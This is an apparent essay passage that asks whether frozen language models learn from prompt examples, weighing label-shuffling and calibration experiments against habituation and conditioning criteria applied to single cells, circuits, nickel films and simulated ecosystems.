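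*In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave every example in a prompt the same label, and accuracy fell to 12% or less across six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. When the examples had varied nonsense labels ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"), the models put 42–67% of their probability on those labels and less than 0.2% on a meaningful answer such as "dog". The paper argues that in-context adaptation amounts to retrieving words from the labels shown in the prompt, and that a rational learner would treat the varied nonsense labels as uninformative.

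The experiment shows how strong the effect of exposure can be, but it can't show that pairing has no effect when a prompt contains a relation between inputs and labels. Five nonsense labels in a row are good evidence that the next answer will also be nonsense, even if they don't indicate which label is right. Giving every example the same label also isn't a random control, because it changes how often each label appears as well as removing the relation.

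Engineers already use something like a test for sensitization. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a method that replaces the question with an empty input such as "N/A" and measures the probability the model assigns to each label. If the model assigns 70% to "positive" and 30% to "negative" for "N/A", and 60% and 40% for a real sentence, dividing the second pair by the first and rescaling gives 39% and 61%, so the corrected answer is "negative". A biologist would similarly check how often cells contract when no tone sounds. Another version uses random words from the task's own texts, which gives a more realistic baseline.

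### Tests on newer models

Gao and Gao's work with foo/bar labels is the best recent evidence for an acquired relation. When they swapped the labels, which leaves exposure and format unchanged, the models' answers swapped too. They also repeated the analysis with meaningful words as labels. The part of the model's preference that followed the examples came from the same types of components as before, while the part that followed the words' meanings came from elsewhere in the model. Learning from pairs and relying on known meanings can therefore both contribute to a single answer. Their models are small, so the 2023 conclusion that only large models can learn a task from examples no longer holds for simple categories.

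Small models still have trouble following reversed labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), they followed reversed sentiment labels 51.6% of the time on one dataset and 52.6% on another, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The paper puts more emphasis on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate counts predictions that match both the true label and its reverse. With two labels, no prediction can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

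In other tests, models did switch to reversed labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model did so for financial news with three labels, but needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. That fits the odds calculation if the model starts with much higher odds on the labels' usual meanings.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested transformers, state-space models and hybrids of the two with swapped labels, scoring them by the new rule. On tasks that depend on understanding the text, such as detecting hate speech, all of them improved with examples, including Mamba2 (1.3 billion parameters) and Zamba2 (1.2 billion), which had gained nothing or got worse from examples with ordinary labels. Transformers improved most as the number of examples grew, but since state-space models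 also improved, picking up a new relation doesn't require a cache that keeps every token. These results don't directly contradict the finding that small models fail to reverse their answers, because a model's accuracy under the new rule can rise from, say, 15% to 40% while it still gives the old answer most of the time.

In the experiment closest to a true shuffle, *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) exchanged labels among audio clips in prompts to Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, which kept the same labels in use. In all the core tasks, the models followed the required answer format as often with exchanged labels as with correct ones. The paper infers that the models mostly use examples to learn the format and the available labels, not how sounds and labels correspond. Format compliance alone can't support that inference, since a model could learn the format from any pairing. Testing it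 requires measuring accuracy on the task. Because the models were already trained on these tasks, such as transcribing speech, a small loss of accuracy would again be compatible with a model that uses the pairs.

Random labels therefore still reduce performance only slightly on some familiar tasks, and models pick up new mappings when the labels are arbitrary. Much of this recent evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is less certain how strongly the familiar meanings of labels influence the largest current models.

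### De Wynter's tests of learning

De Wynter uses artificial tasks, most of them on strings of symbols, to avoid familiar meanings. In the formal argument, in-context adaptation counts as learning if a frozen model together with its prompt meets learning theory's condition of low error on new cases. The condition is stricter than usual, because the error must stay low even when the new cases come from a different distribution than the examples.

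The argument also yields a prediction about instructions. If $p$ is the instruction, $e_1,\dots,e_n$ are the examples and $y$ is a possible answer, then, treating the parts of the prompt as independent pieces of evidence,

$$\Pr(y \mid p, e_1,\dots,e_n) \propto \Pr(y)\,\Pr(p \mid y)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(e_i \mid y).$$

The instruction contributes one factor however many examples there are, so its influence should shrink as they accumulate.

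De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples and 1.89 million predictions per model. Some prompts contained only examples, while others added a description of the task, the code that generated the data, automatically improved instructions or worked reasoning steps. One test set resembled the examples, and four differed from them by increasing amounts. In the pattern-matching task, for instance, the average string grew from 40 characters to 179. Five percent of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95%.

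The table gives the highest average accuracy across the models for any type of prompt. Where de Wynter also tested three simple machine-learning methods, it gives the accuracy of the best one. Three of the averages leave out a model whose prompts ran too long.

| Task | Language models | Simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check whether a path visits every point of a network once | 89% | – |
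| Check a vending machine's final balance | 81% | 84% |
| Decide whether a string has an even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Check moves that fill a gap in a maze path | 77% | – |
| Check the result of adding and removing items on a stack | 73% | 72% |
| Check a full route through a maze | 63% | – |
| Decide whether one string is another reversed | 61% | 72% |
| Calculate a vending machine's balance | 16% | – |

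Average accuracy was usually highest with 50 to 100 examples, far more than a typical foo/bar prompt contains. Accuracy differed by 31 points between two similar tasks, finding a pattern and checking a maze route, although both need only a simple machine with a fixed number of states. The simple methods did better than the prompted models on three of the five tasks where de Wynter ran them, but they trained on 2,000 examples, at least 20 times as many as any prompt contained.

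Accuracy also fell as the test cases differed more from the examples. It fell most steeply for prompts with worked reasoning, about three times as steeply as for prompts with examples alone. Mainly for this reason, de Wynter concludes that in-context adaptation is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

Several variations tested what the models were using:

- Replacing the instructions with random words made little difference once there were enough examples, as the formula predicts. On the even-zeros task, the best average was 80% either way.
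- Replacing the reasoning steps inside the examples with random words did much more harm and brought average accuracy down to 23%, largely because the models' output became unusable.
- Putting the same examples in a different order barely mattered. In GPT-4o, the average was 48% for both orders, but it fell to 43% when every question came with a fresh set of examples.
- An untrained model, with random weights, scored zero on all five tasks it attempted. The implicit weight update exists in such a model too, so this test separates systems that the equivalence treats alike.

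None of these variations is a random control in Rescorla's sense. One condition, run only on GPT-4o, used random labels, but it also randomised the labels of the test cases. No learner could beat chance on such a test, so the result can't show how much the original relation had contributed. In another condition, GPT-4o saw examples with only one label, and its average accuracy was as high as before. This need not contradict the collapse in *In-Context Fixation*, because de Wynter's test sets contained both labels in nearly equal numbers. A model that always repeated the one label it had seen would score about 50%. GPT-4o averaged 48% with examples alone, so its accuracy can't show whether it was learning or just repeating the label.

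De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, so a model could also raise its score just by learning to reply with 0 or 1. When de Wynter excluded such answers, average accuracy for prompts with examples alone rose from 43% to 53%, barely better than guessing. On the task of filling a gap in a maze path, accuracy with these prompts was 9% with two examples and 77% with 100. A model could climb from 9% to about 50% by learning the format and then guessing, so only the last 27 points require learning the relation between mazes and labels.

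Shuffling the examples' labels while scoring against the true answers would directly test where those 27 points came from. The prompts should contain only examples, since a description can state the rule. If accuracy with 100 shuffled examples were only about 50%, the models would have learned the relation from the correctly labeled examples. If it stayed near 77%, they must have already known how to check a maze.

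## Whether the criteria admit too much

Some frozen-weight models use the relation between sentences and labels in a prompt, much as a conditioned *Paramecium* would use the relation between tone and shock. If the cell's response counts as learning, it seems inconsistent to deny that the model's does. In full, this parity argument is:

1. Simple organisms count as learners because they pass certain behavioural tests.
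2. Those tests set no conditions on a system's material or origin.
3. Some frozen-weight models pass tests of the same kind.
4. Therefore, those models learn in the same minimal sense.

### Objections to the premises

A critic can reply that the tests only provide evidence of learning, and that the strength of this evidence depends on the system tested. A temperature of 39°C suggests infection in a person but not in a cup of tea. Similarly, a declining response might be good evidence of learning in Stentor, which shares relevant molecules with animals, and poor evidence in a machine. But a declining response is part of the definition of habituation, while a high temperature is not part of the definition of infection. Biologists also called the change in Stentor habituation long before the recent work on its chemistry. If the tests are evidence of some hidden process, the critic has to name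 one that Stentor, slime moulds and sea snails share and language models lack. An internal change caused by past stimuli does not qualify, because a model's cache also changes in that way.

Material does matter under some definitions of learning. Burgos (2018), in *Is a Nervous System Necessary for Learning?*, found that most behavioural definitions allow learning without a nervous system but tend to exclude machines, because they mention only living organisms. That restriction doesn't affect the experiments, though, because experimenters could still measure the same things when De Houwer and Hughes replaced "organism" with "system". A better objection is that the test for spontaneous recovery favours systems that change when left alone, as organisms do and transformers don't. But this is a difference in behaviour, and some non-living systems also change when left alone.

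The phrase "tests of the same kind" raises a further difficulty. The case for *Stentor* rests mainly on habituation, and nobody has shown that a transformer's response recovers as habituation requires. The better evidence about models concerns pairing, so the closest comparison is with the tone-and-shock experiment on *Paramecium*, which nobody has yet independently replicated. A defender could use rats instead, which everyone agrees can be conditioned, but the first premise would then be much less plausible, since few people think that rats count as learners *only* because they pass these tests.

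Someone who accepts all three premises may still think the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to any circuit, crystal or set of equations that passed the tests.

### A circuit that habituates

Smart and colleagues describe an electrical circuit that habituates. It contains a resistor, a capacitor (which stores charge) and a diode (which lets current flow in only one direction). The capacitor's voltage acts as the memory. The output is roughly the amount by which the incoming voltage exceeds the capacitor's, or zero if it doesn't.

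If each one-volt pulse closes half the gap between the capacitor's voltage and the input, and the capacitor loses half its voltage before the next pulse, the output at the start of successive pulses is 1.00, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.67 volts. If the experimenter waits until the output has levelled off and then skips three pulses, the output recovers to 0.96 volts at the next one. The circuit therefore has both hallmarks that Smart and colleagues consider necessary. A thermostat doesn't, because it turns the heating on at the same temperature however often the room has cooled.

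With only one kind of input, the circuit can't show stimulus specificity, so an experimenter can't tell whether it has habituated or merely adapted. A stricter standard that required stimulus specificity would exclude the circuit, but an engineer could meet that standard by adding a separate unit for a second kind of input.

### Nickel compounds

*Habituation based synaptic plasticity and organismic learning in a quantum perovskite* reports habituation in a thin film of a nickel compound exposed to hydrogen. The hydrogen splits into protons and electrons, which enter the film and make it conduct less well. The change is reversible because the film holds the hydrogen only weakly. The film is more like the slime moulds that absorbed salt than like Stentor, because it also takes up the substance it responds to. If the slime moulds' change is described as acquired tolerance, there is reason to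 doubt that the film's change is learning.

Some nickel compounds, including nickel oxide exposed to hydrogen, do not meet the usual definition of spontaneous recovery because they recovered only after a change in their surroundings or an opposing stimulus. Smart and colleagues report that one group calls this "pseudo spontaneous recovery". Nickel oxide that receives electrical pulses does meet the definition, though an engineer who wanted to store data in it would regard its recovery as a fault.

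The way researchers measure a response can also make it look like habituation. *Electromagnetic Radiation Stimulated Learning in Perovskite Nickelates* describes a film that received ten cycles of ultraviolet light, each with ten minutes on and ten minutes off. The response was the change in resistance from the start of each cycle, and it shrank over the cycles.

A film could produce this result without changing how it responds to light. Suppose the light can shift the resistance by at most 100 units, each exposure covers half of the remaining distance, and each period of darkness undoes half of the total shift. The first three exposures then shift the resistance by 50, 37.5 and 34.4 units, because each later cycle starts partway to the limit. But the total shift at the end of each exposure grows, from 50 to 62.5 and then 65.6. This film is a linear system, so its total shift can't habituate.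 It appears to habituate only because each change is measured from the resistance at the start of that cycle.

### Simulated ecosystems

Samanta, Hazan and Levin (2026), in *Training Ecosystems*, looked for learning in a simulation of two species. They call the species predator and prey, although in their equations each simply slows the other's growth:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r_x x\left(1-\frac{x+\alpha_{xy}y}{K_x}\right), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = r_y y\left(1-\frac{y+\alpha_{yx}x}{K_y}\right).$$

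Here $x$ and $y$ are the numbers of prey and predators, $r_x$ and $r_y$ are growth rates, and the two $\alpha$s measure how strongly each species holds back the other. $K_x$ and $K_y$ limit the populations. All these parameters stayed fixed during a run. The stimulus was a brief addition of prey, repeated at regular intervals. The response was the time the prey population took to return to within 5% of its previous level.

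Across about 220,000 combinations of settings, recovery times fell over successive stimuli in 3.2% of cases, which Samanta and colleagues count as habituation. They rose in 30.0%, which the researchers count as sensitization, and showed no clear trend in the rest. (The ranges they list would give about 423,000 combinations, so these percentages may not be exact.)

The case for habituation is weak. Samanta and colleagues report no test for spontaneous recovery, which here would mean that recovery times lengthen again after the stimuli stop. In the setting they examined most closely, recovery times fell only when the added prey amounted to more than about 80% of the population. Habituation in animals, by contrast, is usually stronger with weak stimuli.

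The classification also depends on the measure. Samanta and colleagues separately measured how far the prey population's level had shifted after each recovery. Among the combinations that showed a trend on both measures, 90.6% counted as sensitization by recovery time and as habituation by the size of the shift.

Some of the sensitization may have a simpler explanation. Species that follow these equations coexist stably only if $\alpha_{xy}\alpha_{yx}$ is less than 1. In 21 of the 36 pairs of values in the stated ranges, the product is greater than 1, so a small disturbance can grow instead of fading. Lengthening recovery times could then mean that the system is moving away from equilibrium. When Samanta and colleagues used values from three published ecological models, recovery times showed no trend.

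The ecosystems and the hydrogen-treated materials are poor examples of the criteria admitting too much, because they haven't met even the two necessary hallmarks. The capacitor circuit and the electrically stimulated nickel oxide are better examples.

### Accepting every case

One response is to accept that anything that passes the tests learns. Samanta and colleagues expect learning to be nearly everywhere and call its possible prevalence "a feature, not a bug". They add that a mathematical description of a system doesn't show that it isn't learning, any more than a physical description of a brain does. This response holds every system to the same standard, and some don't meet it. A thermostat fails the tests, as do about two-thirds of the simulated ecosystems, even by a generous measure.

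If a capacitor also meets the criteria, "the model learns" becomes a much less interesting claim. Someone who asks whether a language model learns from its prompt probably wants to know what it can pick up, how reliably and for how long, and the claim answers none of these questions. An uninformative claim can still be true, so this is a reason to say more about the model rather than to deny that it learns.

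### Requiring a living system

Another response is to require that the learner be alive and that the change help it stay alive. Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, draws on earlier work of this kind, including Pamela Lyon's "biogenic" approach, which connects advanced cognition with basic metabolic functions through sensing and movement. Šekrst proposes four criteria for minimal cognition:

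- The system uses feedback to regulate its behaviour.
- It keeps its internal conditions within the limits that it needs to survive.
- Past interactions with its surroundings change its structure or behaviour.
- It can adjust over different timescales in ways that prepare it for the future.

A bent branch retains a trace of past forces, but Šekrst does not count this as memory because the trace does nothing to keep the tree alive. The same reasoning rules out the capacitor's charge and a language model's cache, since the model has no internal conditions it must maintain to survive.

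Lyon published her approach in 2006, and related ideas about self-maintaining systems are decades older, so nobody invented this requirement to exclude language models. These ideas address what makes a change good or bad for the system itself. The requirement also doesn't exclude all machines. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby, on whose work Šekrst relies, held that a system could reorganise itself to keep its essential variables within limits without being alive.

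But Šekrst's criteria are for cognition, and only the one about past interactions directly concerns learning. If all four were necessary for learning, they would exclude some cases researchers already accept. The light-sensitive kidney cells are alive, but responding less to flashes doesn't help them survive. A spinal cord can't maintain itself outside a body, yet Lab Manager, describing De Houwer and Hughes's definition, includes it among the systems that might learn.

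The criteria may also admit suntans, which most people would not call learning. In an experiment that Šekrst counts as evidence of memory, researchers exposed 19 soil fungi to mild heat of 35°C and later to 40°C. Eight grew better at 40°C than fungi of the same species that had not had the milder treatment. Šekrst acknowledges that others call such effects acclimation. A suntan works in much the same way, since mild exposure to sunlight causes a lasting change that protects the skin from later exposure.

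### Requiring a benefit

A weaker requirement is that the change benefit the learner, whether or not the learner maintains itself. Like Rescorla's definition of learning, this can't sensibly apply to every instance. In another experiment that Šekrst describes, a fungus grew from a block of wood towards a new piece of wood. Researchers then moved the original block to fresh soil, where the fungus grew back mainly on the side that had faced the new piece. Šekrst counts this as memory even though there was no longer any wood there to reach, but notes that this side may simply have had more fragments capable of growing. *Habits as learning enhancers* points out that De Houwer's definition doesn't require learning to be advantageous.

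The philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of function allows for such exceptions. As *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* explains, a learning mechanism has the function of producing the kinds of behaviour that caused it to spread. It can fail to do so on a particular occasion and still have that function. There is independent reason to accept this idea, because it also explains how a heart or an eye can malfunction.

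As a requirement for learning, however, it again excludes the engineered kidney cells, because their response to light did not evolve. Biologists also did not have to establish why the slime mould's response to quinine evolved before they called the change in that response habituation.

It also may not exclude language models. Training favours weights that predict text well. If adapting to context improves those predictions, the model has this ability because of what the ability did during training. A critic could require selection for survival rather than for a better score, but then the real requirement is self-maintenance again.

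### Kinds and degrees of learning

The most useful response is to distinguish kinds and degrees of learning. Barron and colleagues argue that different definitions suit different experiments, and De Houwer and Hughes, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, call definitions "tools at the service of better science". Researchers can then say that a circuit habituates without implying that it learns associations, and ask how many relations a system can acquire and how long it retains them.

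These measures don't produce a single ranking. A language model can learn an arbitrary relation between sentences and labels from a few examples, which nobody has shown in Stentor. But Stentor's response recovers without further input, and it habituates faster when stimulated again hours later, whereas a frozen transformer retains nothing from its context once that context is cleared.

Requiring associative learning wouldn't exclude all simple devices. *Experimental demonstration of third-order memristor-based artificial sensory nervous system for neuro-inspired robotics* describes a circuit built around a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on past electrical signals. After 50 signals representing touch, the circuit became less sensitive. It stayed highly sensitive when signals representing electric shock accompanied the touch signals, but not when it received shock signals alone.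 The early work on Stentor with light and shock lacked this shock-only comparison. The evidence would be stronger with another control that received touch and shock signals at separate times.

Other devices imitate conditioning more closely. The circuit in *Mimicking associative learning using an ion-trapping non-volatile synaptic organic electrochemical transistor* associates light with pressure from a finger. *Neuromimetic Circuits with Synaptic Devices based on Strongly Correlated Electron Systems* (2014) simulates a circuit that shows conditioning, unlearning and sensitization, and, after a small modification, habituation.

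A higher standard would require a system to learn many arbitrary relations, including ones its designer didn't plan for. That would probably exclude these devices. On present evidence it would also exclude *Paramecium* and *Stentor*, while language models that learn invented labels would pass. Requirements about what a system can learn therefore tend to exclude single cells before they exclude language models. Requiring the system to be alive would exclude language models and admit single cells, but that requirement concerns what kind of thing the system is, not what it has learned.

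### From learning to cognition and experience

Pla-Mauri and Solé call habituation and sensitization "simple cognitive abilities". By that usage, anything that habituates has some cognition by definition, but we learn nothing more about what it can do. The habituating gene circuit they simulate has three variables: a receptor, a repressor that decays slowly and an output that the repressor reduces. These variables and the stimulus fully explain the declining response, so there is no reason to suppose that the circuit also has beliefs or goals.

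Evidence of learning can support broader conclusions about an animal because researchers often know that it has other abilities too, such as searching for food, remembering places and choosing between actions. The same inference is much weaker for a system known only to pass one test.

Cognition may not require learning either. As Šekrst reports, van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken argued in 2006 that the coordination of sensing and movement separates cognition from mere metabolism. One of their examples is how *E. coli* steers towards food, which relies on sensory adaptation, not habituation. On these definitions, a bacterium could have minimal cognition without learning, and a capacitor circuit that learns could still lack cognition.

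The step from learning to experience is even larger. Lövdén and colleagues note that learning is possible without awareness, and they avoid the word "experience" in their definition partly because few people would accept that computers have experiences. The kind of learning that Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka link to consciousness is much richer than these minimal tests require.

By the same parity argument, anyone who infers that a language model has experiences merely because it learns from pairs in a prompt should infer the same about the memristor circuit, whose sensitivity to touch depends on whether shocks accompany the touch. The argument doesn't show that language models lack cognition or experience, but evidence for either would have to come from something other than passing these tests.
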